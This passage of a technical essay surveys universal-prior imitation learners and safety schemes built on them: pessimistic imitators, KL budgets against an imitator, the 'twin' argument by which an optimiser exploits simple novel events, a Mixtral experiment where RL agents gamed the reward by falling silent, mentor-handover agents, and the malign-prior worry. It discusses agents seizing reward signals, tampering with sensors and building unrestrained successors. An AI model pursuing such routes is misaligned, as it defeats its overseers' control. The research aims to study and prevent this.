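The mistake comes from a single factor in Bayes' rule. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the learner observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

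$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention, a value set from outside the model. The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would act this way, then drops out. The learner still updates on observations under both rules, and these can correct the false belief, though slowly if they are weak. If each hint about the prize is right 60% of the time, it takes six contrary hints to outweigh one of the learner's own actions.

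The two rules agree when the learner can see everything the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often rich enough to identify the task, which limits the problem. When they aren't, the learner has to know what caused the expert's actions, and the record may not show this.

In the earlier example, some doctors always prescribed drug A and the others always prescribed drug B. The imitator acted like one consistent doctor because it updated on its first prescription. If it treats its prescriptions as interventions, its weights stay at 50% for each kind of doctor, and it switches between the drugs at random. But if the doctors had instead chosen the drug after seeing a blood test that the record leaves out, an imitator that prescribed drug A and updated on that choice would conclude that the patient has the illness drug A treats. The list of prescriptions could be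 the same in both cases.

Conditioning a predictor on success causes a similar error. Suppose a predictor learns from records of people who either kept a pound or spent it on a lottery ticket, and only ticket buyers became millionaires. If it is conditioned on becoming a millionaire, it will always buy a ticket, as if it had learned that this ticket would win. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is itself an action, so it provides no information about the world.

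### Ortega's universal imitator

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (March 2026), by the same Ortega, applies the intervention rule to a universal mixture. Each hypothesis is a program that generates the whole interaction, actions and observations alike. After $t$ cycles, the weight of program $p$ is

$$w(p\mid h_{\le t})\ \propto\ w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

The product includes only the world's responses, so an action changes what each program predicts next but not the programs' weights. To act, the agent picks a program with probability proportional to its weight, then samples an action from that program's prediction.

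This rule prevents the false confidence but makes it harder to learn what to do. Two programs may predict the same response from the world to every action but predict different next actions. The agent's own actions then provide no evidence for either program. Demonstrations provide evidence because the agent receives them as observations. But a program could predict every demonstration correctly and still generate different behaviour when the agent acts.

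Ortega's solution is a protocol that hides whose turn it is. For example, in a stream of maths problems, a coin toss decides whether the world or the agent writes each answer, and the agent has to predict the answer without knowing which. Its target is the answer the world would have written. If a human normally supplies the answers, the target is what the human would write given the history so far, including any mistakes the agent has already made.

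The coin allows the proof to carry a bound on prediction over to action. Let $\Delta_i$ be the KL divergence between the world's distribution for answer $i$ and the agent's forecast, and let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the agent has to answer. Neither depends on the toss. On average, then, the space adds $\rho_i\Delta_i$ to the error on the agent's own answers and $(1-\rho_i)\Delta_i$ to its error in predicting the world's answers. If $\rho_i/(1-\rho_i)$ is never more than $r$, the first total is at most $r$ times the second. Dominance limits the second total, as it does for ordinary prediction, so

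$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[D_t]\ \le\ r\,C_\mu,\qquad C_\mu=-\ln w(\mu)$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence on the agent's $t$-th answer and $\mu$ is the program that generates the world's side.

Suppose $\mu$ is a million bits long. With a fair coin, $r$ is 1 and the limit is 693,000, the same as for passive prediction. If the agent has to answer 99% of the time, $r$ is 99 and the limit is about 69 million. When each space has only one possible target answer, these limits also apply to the expected number of wrong answers. But $\mu$ has to generate the problems and the world's reactions as well as the human's answers, so it may be much longer than the shortest program for the human alone.

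The target can be any behaviour that a program can compute. Ortega proves this by constructing a schedule in which every possible problem keeps coming back and new problems appear at arbitrarily late times. The agent makes only finitely many large errors even though new problems keep appearing, so memorising past answers can't explain its success. The agent also learns the target when different kinds of problem have different rules. For example, the right answer might be the reward-maximising plan when a problem describes a decision with stated rewards, and an apology that follows human norms when a problem requires one.

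This agent can therefore learn reward maximisation by imitation. The theorem implies human-like behaviour only on problems where a human supplies the answers. If an optimal planner supplies the answers to some problems, the agent comes to follow a goal-optimal policy on them.

The guarantee requires that the coin's bias not depend on the answer to come, though it may depend on anything the agent has already seen. If a teacher demonstrates only when she privately expects an unusual answer, and otherwise lets the agent respond, her demonstrations are a biased sample of what she would have done on the agent's turns. The guarantee also fails if the agent can tell whose turn it is, for example because its own turns always begin with the word "exam". It could then predict every demonstration correctly and still act differently on its own turns.

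Even when the protocol holds, a finite number of errors can include a fatal one. Ortega says the results are not safety guarantees, because they limit how far the agent departs from the target answers but not the consequences of those answers or departures.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues aim for something closer to safety. They want events that are unlikely with the human in charge to stay unlikely when the imitator takes over, in an environment that never restarts. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to act instead.

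The weights depend only on the actions the human chose, so the imitator doesn't learn from its own. Rank the policies by weight, with $\pi_1$ the heaviest. Policy $\pi_n$ counts as a leading hypothesis if

$$w(\pi_n\mid h_{<t})\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h_{<t})$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses. If $\Pi_t$ is the set of leading hypotheses, the probabilities of taking action $a$ unaided and of asking for help are

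$$\pi^{\text{i}}(a\mid h_{<t})=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_t}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \theta_t=1-\sum_a\pi^{\text{i}}(a\mid h_{<t})$$

Suppose an imitator is driving, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and three policies have weights of 70%, 28% and 2%. The third falls below the threshold and drops out.

| Action | First policy | Second policy | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Go | 20% | 10% | 10% |
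| Swerve | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the human to choose | | | 30% |

A weighted average of the two leading policies would swerve about 9% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never swerves on its own, because one serious hypothesis implies that the human wouldn't swerve. If swerving is right, the human can still do it when asked.

The requests become rarer as the leading hypotheses come to agree. If $\pi^*$ is the human's policy and there are $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

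$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ s,\qquad s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^*)}+12\Big)$$

The bound limits the sum of the cubes of $\theta_t$, rather than the squares as an ordinary prediction bound would, because the imitator sees what the human would do only when it asks, which happens with probability $\theta_t$. A finite sum of cubes forces $\theta_t$ towards zero, but the requests may never stop. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times on average in the first million steps and would keep asking indefinitely.

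In the travel-agency example with 531,441 candidate policies, Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a restaurant recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations. No clients quit, as they would have if their recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes. The theorem's bound is far looser. If all the policies start with equal weight, it limits the sum of cubes to about $2\times10^{50}$.

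The human's policy remains among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^*)$, so $\alpha$ must be much smaller than the policy's starting weight. This makes the limit on requests grow at least as fast as the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^*)$. For a person whose policy takes a million bits, that is more than $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the human act alone at first, which can quickly raise the true policy's weight if many rival policies make different predictions early on, but helps little if the rivals are ruled out one at a time, as in the example with the two buttons.

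### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

While the human's policy is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator can't take an action unaided with a higher probability than the human would. It also asks with probability $\theta_t$, in which case the human chooses. Adding the two routes gives

$$P(a)\ \le\ (1+\theta_t)\,\pi^*(a\mid h_{<t})$$

So the probability of any history is at most its probability under the human multiplied by the product of the factors $(1+\theta_t)$. If the values of $\theta_t$ never added up to more than 5, that product would be at most $e^5$, or about 148. An event with a probability of one in a billion under the human would then have a probability below one in six million.

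Unfortunately, only the cubes have a finite sum, and that limit is an average. A bad event might happen mainly in those rare histories where the imitator asks unusually often. Let $p$ be the probability that the event happens within $t$ steps if the human acts throughout. Let $P$ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the human's policy remains a leading hypothesis. A step in the proof gives

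$$P\ \le\ p\,\exp\!\Big[\big(t^2s/P\big)^{1/3}\Big]$$

If $p$ is zero, $P$ must be zero as well. As $p$ approaches zero, the upper bound on $P$ does too, but only about as fast as $1/(\ln(1/p))^3$.

With the travel-agency numbers, this limit on $P$ falls below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. The theorem therefore shows that a learner that starts out ignorant can in principle keep unlikely events unlikely, but it gives no usable limit for an ordinary one-in-a-billion accident. The 20 runs are better evidence that the method works in practice, though only for one small problem.

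The result also requires that neither the environment nor the human reacts to whether the imitator or the human chose an action. A client who leaves after learning that a machine made the recommendation would break this condition, even if the recommendation was perfect.

The most demanding assumption is that the human's exact policy is among the hypotheses. Ortega's theorem similarly assumes that the exact program for the world's side is among its hypotheses. Passive prediction depends less on an exact match, because the universal mixture always predicts about as well as its best hypothesis. The pessimistic imitator has no such guarantee. If every leading hypothesis gives a 1% chance to an action that the real human would never take, their minimum is also 1%. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a disaster if the best approximation to the human avoids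 it, but they do not prove this. The lack of a guarantee would also matter if someone used the imitator to limit a reward-seeking agent.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's environment programs assign no probability to its actions, so AIXI can't mistake its own choice for evidence. Even if it predicts the people around it perfectly, it doesn't imitate anyone, because it uses the predictions to gain reward.

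*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of agents that also predict themselves. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will afterwards act as the second mixture predicts. Under certain conditions, its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

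Meulemans and colleagues go further and use a single mixture over programs they call universes. Each universe generates both the agent's actions and everything else the agent experiences. The agent updates the mixture's weights on its own actions as well as its observations, and then plans for reward.

| Agent | What each hypothesis describes | Whether its own actions change the weights | How it chooses |
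|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The environment | No | Highest expected reward |
| Ortega's imitator | The whole interaction | No | Samples from its forecast |
| Pessimistic imitator | The human's policy | No | Lowest probability among leading hypotheses, or asks |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agent | The agent and its environment | Yes | Highest expected reward |

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately count actions as evidence. One reason is that two agents may run similar programs, so what one does is informative about the other. Suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that thinks the other is 90% likely to make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds the other's behaviour fixed, so it always expects more from defecting.

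A Solomonoff prior strengthens the effect because it favours universes in which other agents resemble the agent itself. Describing a universe with two copies of a million-bit policy takes about a million bits plus an instruction to use the program twice, whereas describing one with two unrelated million-bit policies takes about two million.

The same update misled the learner with the boxes because the learner used a model of the expert to interpret its own choice. That choice was random and had no connection with the prize, whereas the two agents in the game are connected. Meulemans and colleagues guarantee accurate predictions in the long run only if the mixture contains the true universe, including the way the agent itself chooses. This is hard to arrange, because a universal agent is usually too complex to be one of its own hypotheses. They solve this with mathematical constructions,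 including oracles that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Human demonstrators don't raise this difficulty if a program can compute their behaviour, even when they think about what the imitator will do.

Suppose such an agent takes over from the fallible expert, with a new pair of boxes in each round. The simplest universe may be one in which the expert is still choosing, because describing a handover requires specifying when it happened and what took over. If this takes 40 extra bits, the agent at first expects to find the prize 90% of the time. It actually finds the prize half the time, so the simpler universe's 40-bit advantage shrinks by about 0.74 bits per round on average, and the agent needs about 54 rounds to learn that it doesn't have the expert's knowledge.

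## What does the imitator do in situations the demonstrations never covered?

When something happens that the demonstrator never faced, an imitator has no recorded actions to copy. Cohen and Hutter think it would still be unlikely to cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone, whereas an advanced imitator probably imitates people well. They conclude that anyone who argues otherwise needs to justify each step with great care.

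One objection is that nobody has gained total control because nobody has been able to. Plenty of people want more power than they have, and we have no record of what a person does with unlimited power. The second half of the argument looks safer, since extinction would kill the person's own family and friends, but it too depends on a judgement about how people would act in a situation that has never come up.

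Suppose a universal predictor is imitating a person with a trait that would matter only if they held great power, and stating the trait takes 60 bits. A program that leaves the trait out starts with $2^{60}$ times the weight of one that includes it, and nothing in the record reduces that ratio. The imitator then acts as if the person lacked the trait, whether the trait is restraint or a desire to dominate others.

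The imitator extrapolates correctly if the traits that explain how someone treats colleagues and neighbours also determine how they would treat people they ruled, because the shortest program then already contains those traits. Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on something like this. It seems plausible for the wish that one's family survive, which affects behaviour throughout a record of ordinary life, but less plausible for restraint in the use of power.

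### Using an imitator to restrain an optimiser

Engineers often want a system that does better than the people it learned from. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a common method for language models, which is to train the model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Engineers hope the reward will improve the behaviour while the penalty keeps it recognisably human. Lambert adds that training on verifiable rewards also uses regularisation, though with different best practices.

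In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an idealised version in which the reference is a universal imitator of trusted humans. They assume that the reward captures only imperfectly what the designers want. They also consider the case where the agent can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by seizing control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering, and is clever enough to see this. In that case, a useful restraint has to keep the agent away from near-maximal reward.

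The restraint is a limit on the KL divergence of the agent's policy $\pi$ from the imitator's policy $\xi$ over all remaining steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\max_{o}\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\xi(a\mid o)}$$

Here $a$ and $o$ stand for whole sequences of future actions and observations, and each action depends only on what came before it. The result is the average evidence, in bits, that an onlooker would collect that the agent rather than the imitator was acting, for whichever observations make this average largest. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do one time in 1,000, that adds about 10 bits. No finite limit allows the agent to do something the imitator would never do.

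The error bound for imitation limits the human's divergence from the imitator, but not the imitator's divergence from the human. Suppose a human never presses a certain red button, while the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The human's divergence from the imitator is then only 0.0145 bits. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of 6.6 bits from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the human.

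Other measures of distance would do worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. If a limit on this distance lets the agent move 1% of the probability, the agent moves it to whichever action maximises reward, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of a human who would never take that action. They prove that under such a limit, only optimal actions become more probable.

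### A twin for every hypothesis

Cohen and colleagues prove that in new situations the imitator can't give a dangerous plan a very small probability if the plan is simple to describe. The budget may therefore not protect us, because it relies on that probability being small enough.

Let $E$ be an event that has just occurred for the first time, such as it becoming likely that the next action will send an email to the White House. Let $\pi_v$ be a policy whose expected utility exceeds a target $v$, set just below the best attainable. The utility function $U$ could be the sum of the rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the expectation uses the mixture's forecasts of the world. A program can find such a policy by searching until one exceeds the target.

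Now give every hypothesis $\nu$ in the imitator's pool a twin, $\nu'$. The twin's program runs $\nu$ as long as $E$ has not happened, and follows $\pi_v$ afterwards. It is longer than the program for $\nu$ by at most

$$\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

bits, where $h$ is the history so far. The table gives invented but reasonable lengths for the four terms.

| Term | What the extra code has to state | Bits |
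|---|---|---|
| $K(E)$ | When to switch | 50 |
| $K(U)$ | The goal, such as adding up the rewards until the final step | 30 |
| $K(v\,\xi(h))$ | The target, multiplied by the probability of the history | 40 |
| $d$ | A search through policies, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements | 300 |
| $\Delta$ | | 420 |

The third term arises because the search can approximate a policy's value from below only if it doesn't divide by the probability of the history, so the program needs a target that hasn't been divided by it either. That probability may be tiny, but stating it roughly takes little more than its exponent. If the observations so far take 20 million bits to encode, the exponent takes about 35 bits, and another seven bits put the target within 1% of the optimum.

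Since one extra bit halves the starting weight, each twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of its original. Until $E$ happens, the two give the same probability to everything, so the record can't change this ratio, however long it is. The weights of all the originals sum to 1, which means the twins together still hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ when $E$ occurs. From then on they all follow $\pi_v$, and so for every series of actions $a$

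$$\xi(a)\ \ge\ 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi_v(a)$$

This is the dominance property again, with the near-optimal policy in place of the truth. Taking logarithms and averaging under $\pi_v$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_v\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \Delta\ \text{bits}$$

(The published theorem divides $\Delta$ by log 2, which makes the bound slightly looser than the last step of the proof allows.) With the numbers in the table, an agent with a budget of 420 bits can pursue its reward almost perfectly after the event. The human's policy doesn't appear in the bound, so the result holds even if the human would never behave this way.

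A budget of 420 bits is easy to exceed by accident. An allowance of 0.001 bits per action sounds strict, but over a million actions it adds up to 1,000 bits. The agent can act exactly as the imitator would until something new happens, which uses none of that total, and then use all of it at once.

Smaller budgets don't remove the danger either, because the divergence is an average. With a budget of 10 bits, the agent can follow $\pi_v$ with probability 2.4% and the imitator the rest of the time, since the average divergence is then at most 0.024 × 420, or about 10 bits. To rule out even a one-in-a-million chance of the near-optimal policy, the designer would have to set the lifetime budget below about 0.0004 bits, which leaves almost no room for the improvements that the reward was supposed to bring.

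The conclusion that the near-optimal policy is harmful comes from the assumptions about the reward, not from the proof. A designer who trusted the reward completely would welcome the result, but would also have no reason to restrain the agent.

### Why a longer record barely helps

The length of the record directly affects $\Delta$ only through the history's probability in the third term, and this effect is small. Otherwise, more demonstrations can help only by covering the simple events, so that the new events still to come take more bits to describe.

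Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The event "the history reaches step $T$" occurs only once, so it is unprecedented when it does, and its complexity is within a constant of $K(T)$. After a million steps, the next power of two is $2^{20}$, which a program can state with little more than the number 20. After a trillion steps, the next one is $2^{40}$, so making the record a million times longer adds only about one bit to the program.

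Some later numbers are simpler still for their size, such as $2^{2^{100}}$. Zvonkin and Levin showed that the complexity of the simplest number beyond $t$ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including $\log \log \log t$.

The proposition counts events at any future time, including step $2^{1000}$, which an agent with a limited lifetime won't reach. But most simple events don't depend on the time step. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in the second month of your life. The recent one takes only a little longer to describe, despite the years in between. They also mention that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

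None of this contradicts the finite bound on the imitator's total error. A group of twins with a share of $2^{-420}$ adds almost nothing to the error in predicting the human. When their event passes and the human carries on as usual, those twins lose their share, but twins that switch at later events keep theirs. The bound allows this because the error measures how far the imitator underestimates the probability of what the human does, so giving a little probability to what the human would never do adds hardly anything.

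### An experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They used the base version, which had only learned to predict text. Mixtral does not explicitly perform Bayesian inference, but its training favours a small divergence from the process behind the data to the model, which is the same quantity the error bound measures.

In the experiment, Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Over a whole conversation, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 nats (about 14 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (about 29 bits) in others.

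They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per token, but had trouble getting it to work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built the limit into the agent's network so that the agent could not exceed it. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it collected far less reward than the others.

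The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher's line is empty, the student tends to leave its own line empty too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silence also takes up few tokens, so more replies fit into the conversation. An agent with a budget of 20 nats used most of it in the first few lines. Once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of this, but an agent with that budget used nearly all of it to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

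With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model, Mixtral, would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the silent agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral learned from.

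Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the same limit on total divergence from Mixtral. Although this halved the divergence allowed per token, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They advise engineers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

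Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won, counting the base model as an agent with a budget of zero. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
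| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

More optimisation made the teacher both worse and simpler. This fits a pattern that Leo Gao and colleagues measured in 2023. When an agent optimises a stand-in for the reward its designers care about, the real reward rises and then falls as the agent moves away from its base policy, roughly following an upside-down parabola.

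Cohen and colleagues' theory makes four claims: an imitator must leave some probability for actions the human would never take, an optimiser can exploit this probability, near-optimal policies are simple, and the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations. They say the experiment doesn't support the third claim. Silence is probably close to optimal for this reward, but it is simple in itself, not because a short program found it by searching for the optimum. They also say that the base model and the training were both too weak to test the theorem directly. The agent also started to fall silent at the beginning of an ordinary conversation, without anything unprecedented happening first.

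The result may also have a more ordinary explanation. A commenter in the forum thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* pointed out that it resembles adversarial examples, tiny changes to a picture that make an image classifier badly wrong. In both cases, an optimiser searches a small region around normal data for inputs or behaviour where a flawed model fails. A model can have such flaws without any preference for short programs. The experiment shows that a small divergence from a predictive model can accompany a large change in behaviour, but it gives weaker evidence that Occam's razor is the reason.

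### Sampling from an imitator and optimising against it

Hutter and Michael Cohen co-wrote both the paper that finds imitators probably safe and the paper that finds them unreliable as a restraint. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different uses of the same probabilities. If the twins have a combined weight of $2^{-420}$, an imitator that samples its actions will in practice never draw one, but an optimiser with a budget of 420 bits can follow their policy every time.

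The same distinction applies to milder forms of optimisation. Drawing 100 plans from an imitator and keeping the one with the highest score makes any given plan at most 100 times (6.6 bits) more probable. That is far too little to reach the twins, but it is enough to find the red button that the imitator presses one time in 100, if the scoring rule favours it. The more plans someone draws, the less we can infer about the plan they keep from the safety of a single sample.

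Krueger's worry also concerns sampling, because he feared that the imitator's best explanation of people might be a planner without human limits. The twins, by contrast, are bad explanations that haven't yet been tested where they would fail, and it takes an optimiser to pick them out. Cohen and Hutter make the same distinction in their policy advice, recommending that regulators treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term.

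But how clear the division is depends on the record. In the example of the 60-bit trait, the leading hypothesis itself was wrong about the person, and an imitator that samples would follow it nearly every time. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument has to rule out that kind of error for actions that could lead to extinction, and the small weight of the twins doesn't help to rule it out.

### Restoring the limit with a pessimistic imitator

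Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary mixture with the pessimistic imitator from the previous section, which takes the minimum over its leading hypotheses. Call it $\nu_\alpha$, after the threshold $\alpha$ for counting as leading. While the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ is among those hypotheses, $\nu_\alpha(a)\le\pi^*(a)$ for every action. A smaller number in the denominator makes the log-ratio larger, and therefore

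$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Every policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the human. If the human would never press the red button, the imitator's probability of pressing it is also zero, so no policy within a finite budget ever presses it. The twins no longer help the optimiser, because adding a hypothesis to a minimum can lower an action's probability but never raise it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

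The guarantee depends on keeping $\pi^*$ among the leading hypotheses, and this can make the imitator very hesitant. For the person with the 60-bit trait, the hypothesis without the trait has $2^{60}$ times the weight of the true one, so $\alpha$ has to be less than $2^{-60}$. If the designer chooses $2^{-70}$, the leading hypotheses also include any twin of the top one that takes fewer than 70 extra bits. After a simple new event, one twin might imply that the person will certainly wait and another that they will certainly go. The minimum probability across the hypotheses is then zero for every action, so the imitator has to ask for help.

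Asking a human is a sensible response to a new situation, but there will always be more simple new events, and a designer can't tell how small $\alpha$ has to be without knowing which of the person's traits are missing from the record. An optimiser attached to this imitator must also be able to decline to act, because there may be no policy within its budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest assigning zero value to an unfinished run, so that the agent acts whenever it can, and letting a human choose when it can't.

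They have not tested this half of their work experimentally, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the leading hypotheses. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis.

### Do rewards extrapolate further than behaviour?

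Any limit on how far an agent can diverge from a human also limits how much better than the human it can be. With a limit of 10 bits, the agent can reliably come up with an idea that the human would have about one time in 1,000. It can't come up with a plan that no human would ever think of. Cohen and colleagues accept this and promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

In the forum thread on the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until you want the system to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that wherever past rewards are a good guide to future rewards, past behaviour is probably a good guide to normal behaviour too. The response was that rewards generalise further than behaviour does. We might happily reward a system for winning at chess, getting us to our destination safely or curing malaria, even if some of its steps made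 no sense as human actions. On this view, there is a lot of room for systems that achieve ordinary goals in ways a human wouldn't.

We can express the objection in bits with an example from chess. Suppose a player finds the best move one time in four. An agent that always plays the best move diverges from that player by two bits per move, or 80 bits over a game of 40 moves. Six such games use 480 bits, more than the 420 bits that were enough for unrestricted optimisation in the earlier example. So when the reference is an ordinary imitator, a lifetime budget that allows a few games of superhuman chess also allows the twins' policy. The pessimistic imitator is better at separating superhuman chess from the twins' policy, because the player sometimes finds the best move and never does what the twins do. But it can't help with a cure for malaria that no demonstrator could have written down.

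The objection is persuasive about capability but weaker on safety. Its examples describe outcomes we would be glad to reward, whereas an agent pursues the reward signal it receives. That signal may match the outcome in every familiar situation but fail to match it in a new one, for instance when the agent finds a way to tamper with the sensor that reports a safe arrival.

### Handing control to a mentor when something is new

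Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a version of AIXI that pursues reward in familiar situations and is cautious in new ones. The rewards it receives lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses about the environment allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it has little to gain and a lot to lose by changing its behaviour.

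The proof uses the twin construction again, this time for environments. For any simple event $E$ that hasn't happened yet, some hypothesis matches the past perfectly and predicts a reward of $-L$ forever once $E$ occurs. If such hypotheses have a combined probability of $p$ when $E$ happens, the agent's expected value, a weighted average of its future rewards, is at most

$$1\cdot(1-p)+(-L)\,p\;=\;1-(L+1)\,p$$

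The expected value falls to −1 or below once $(L+1)\,p\ge2$. The agent's program then hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or AI policy, which keeps control until the expected value rises again. If $p$ is at least $2^{-50}$, an $L$ of $2^{51}$, or about two quadrillion, is enough to trigger the handover.

The agent also avoids setting off such an event itself. It acts only when its expected value is above −1, and it always has an action that keeps the value above −1, so it never chooses one that would complete the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the optimising part of the agent never triggers $E$ until a mentor has. One precedent may not be enough: if $L$ is 1,000 times that threshold, the optimising part can't trigger the event before its 37th occurrence.

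A mentor therefore only has to know a safe thing to do, and doesn't need to recognise every possible catastrophe. The agent's program also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that the agent can learn new strategies from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

Random handovers to the mentors can take up much of the time for a long while. The schedule in the theorem starts one with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and later handovers last longer. If a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, a handover around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps and the next begins about 100 steps after it ends, so mentors are in charge about 70% of the time. By the trillionth step, this falls to about 4%.

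The expected number of handovers for safety has a finite upper limit, but this limit grows in proportion to $L$. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and $L$ is $2^{51}$, the limit is about $10^{20}$ steps. As with the pessimistic imitator, the theorem shows that the approach works in principle but gives little indication of how much help a real agent would need. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether a useful compromise between safety and performance exists.

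They also acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If curing malaria counts as a simple event that no mentor can bring about, the restriction on the agent prevents it just as it would prevent a disaster. The restriction covers a disaster only if a short enough program can recognise it from the history of actions, observations and rewards. "The agent has sent an email to the White House" might qualify, but a gradual loss of human control could take far more bits to define than $L$ allows.

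Ebtekar and Cohen's last worry is that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the new one. The theorem rules out building a successor if no mentor has done so before and a short program can recognise it. But mentors write and run code every day, so the program would have to distinguish code that creates a successor from ordinary code.

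## Could the best-fitting program be an agent with aims of its own?

A universal predictor may contain agents that nobody built, because its hypotheses include every program, and some programs simulate worlds where intelligent life evolves. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* argued that such a program might fit our data better than a direct model of our world. Its inhabitants would produce accurate predictions for a while, then false ones that served their aims. An imitator that relied on this program would copy the human until some important moment, then do what the inhabitants wanted.

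### Why beings in another world would predict our data

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* opens with a case in which people ask a universal predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four kinds of program that could predict a person's typing. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

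The third program may be shorter than the first two, because running time doesn't count and the beginning of the universe is probably simpler to describe than the Earth. But the program also has to specify where and when the typing happens. Picking out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe takes about 290 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes about 60 more. The program also needs instructions for turning events at that spot into letters.

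Christiano thought the fourth kind of program might find the typing more cheaply. His argument runs roughly as follows:

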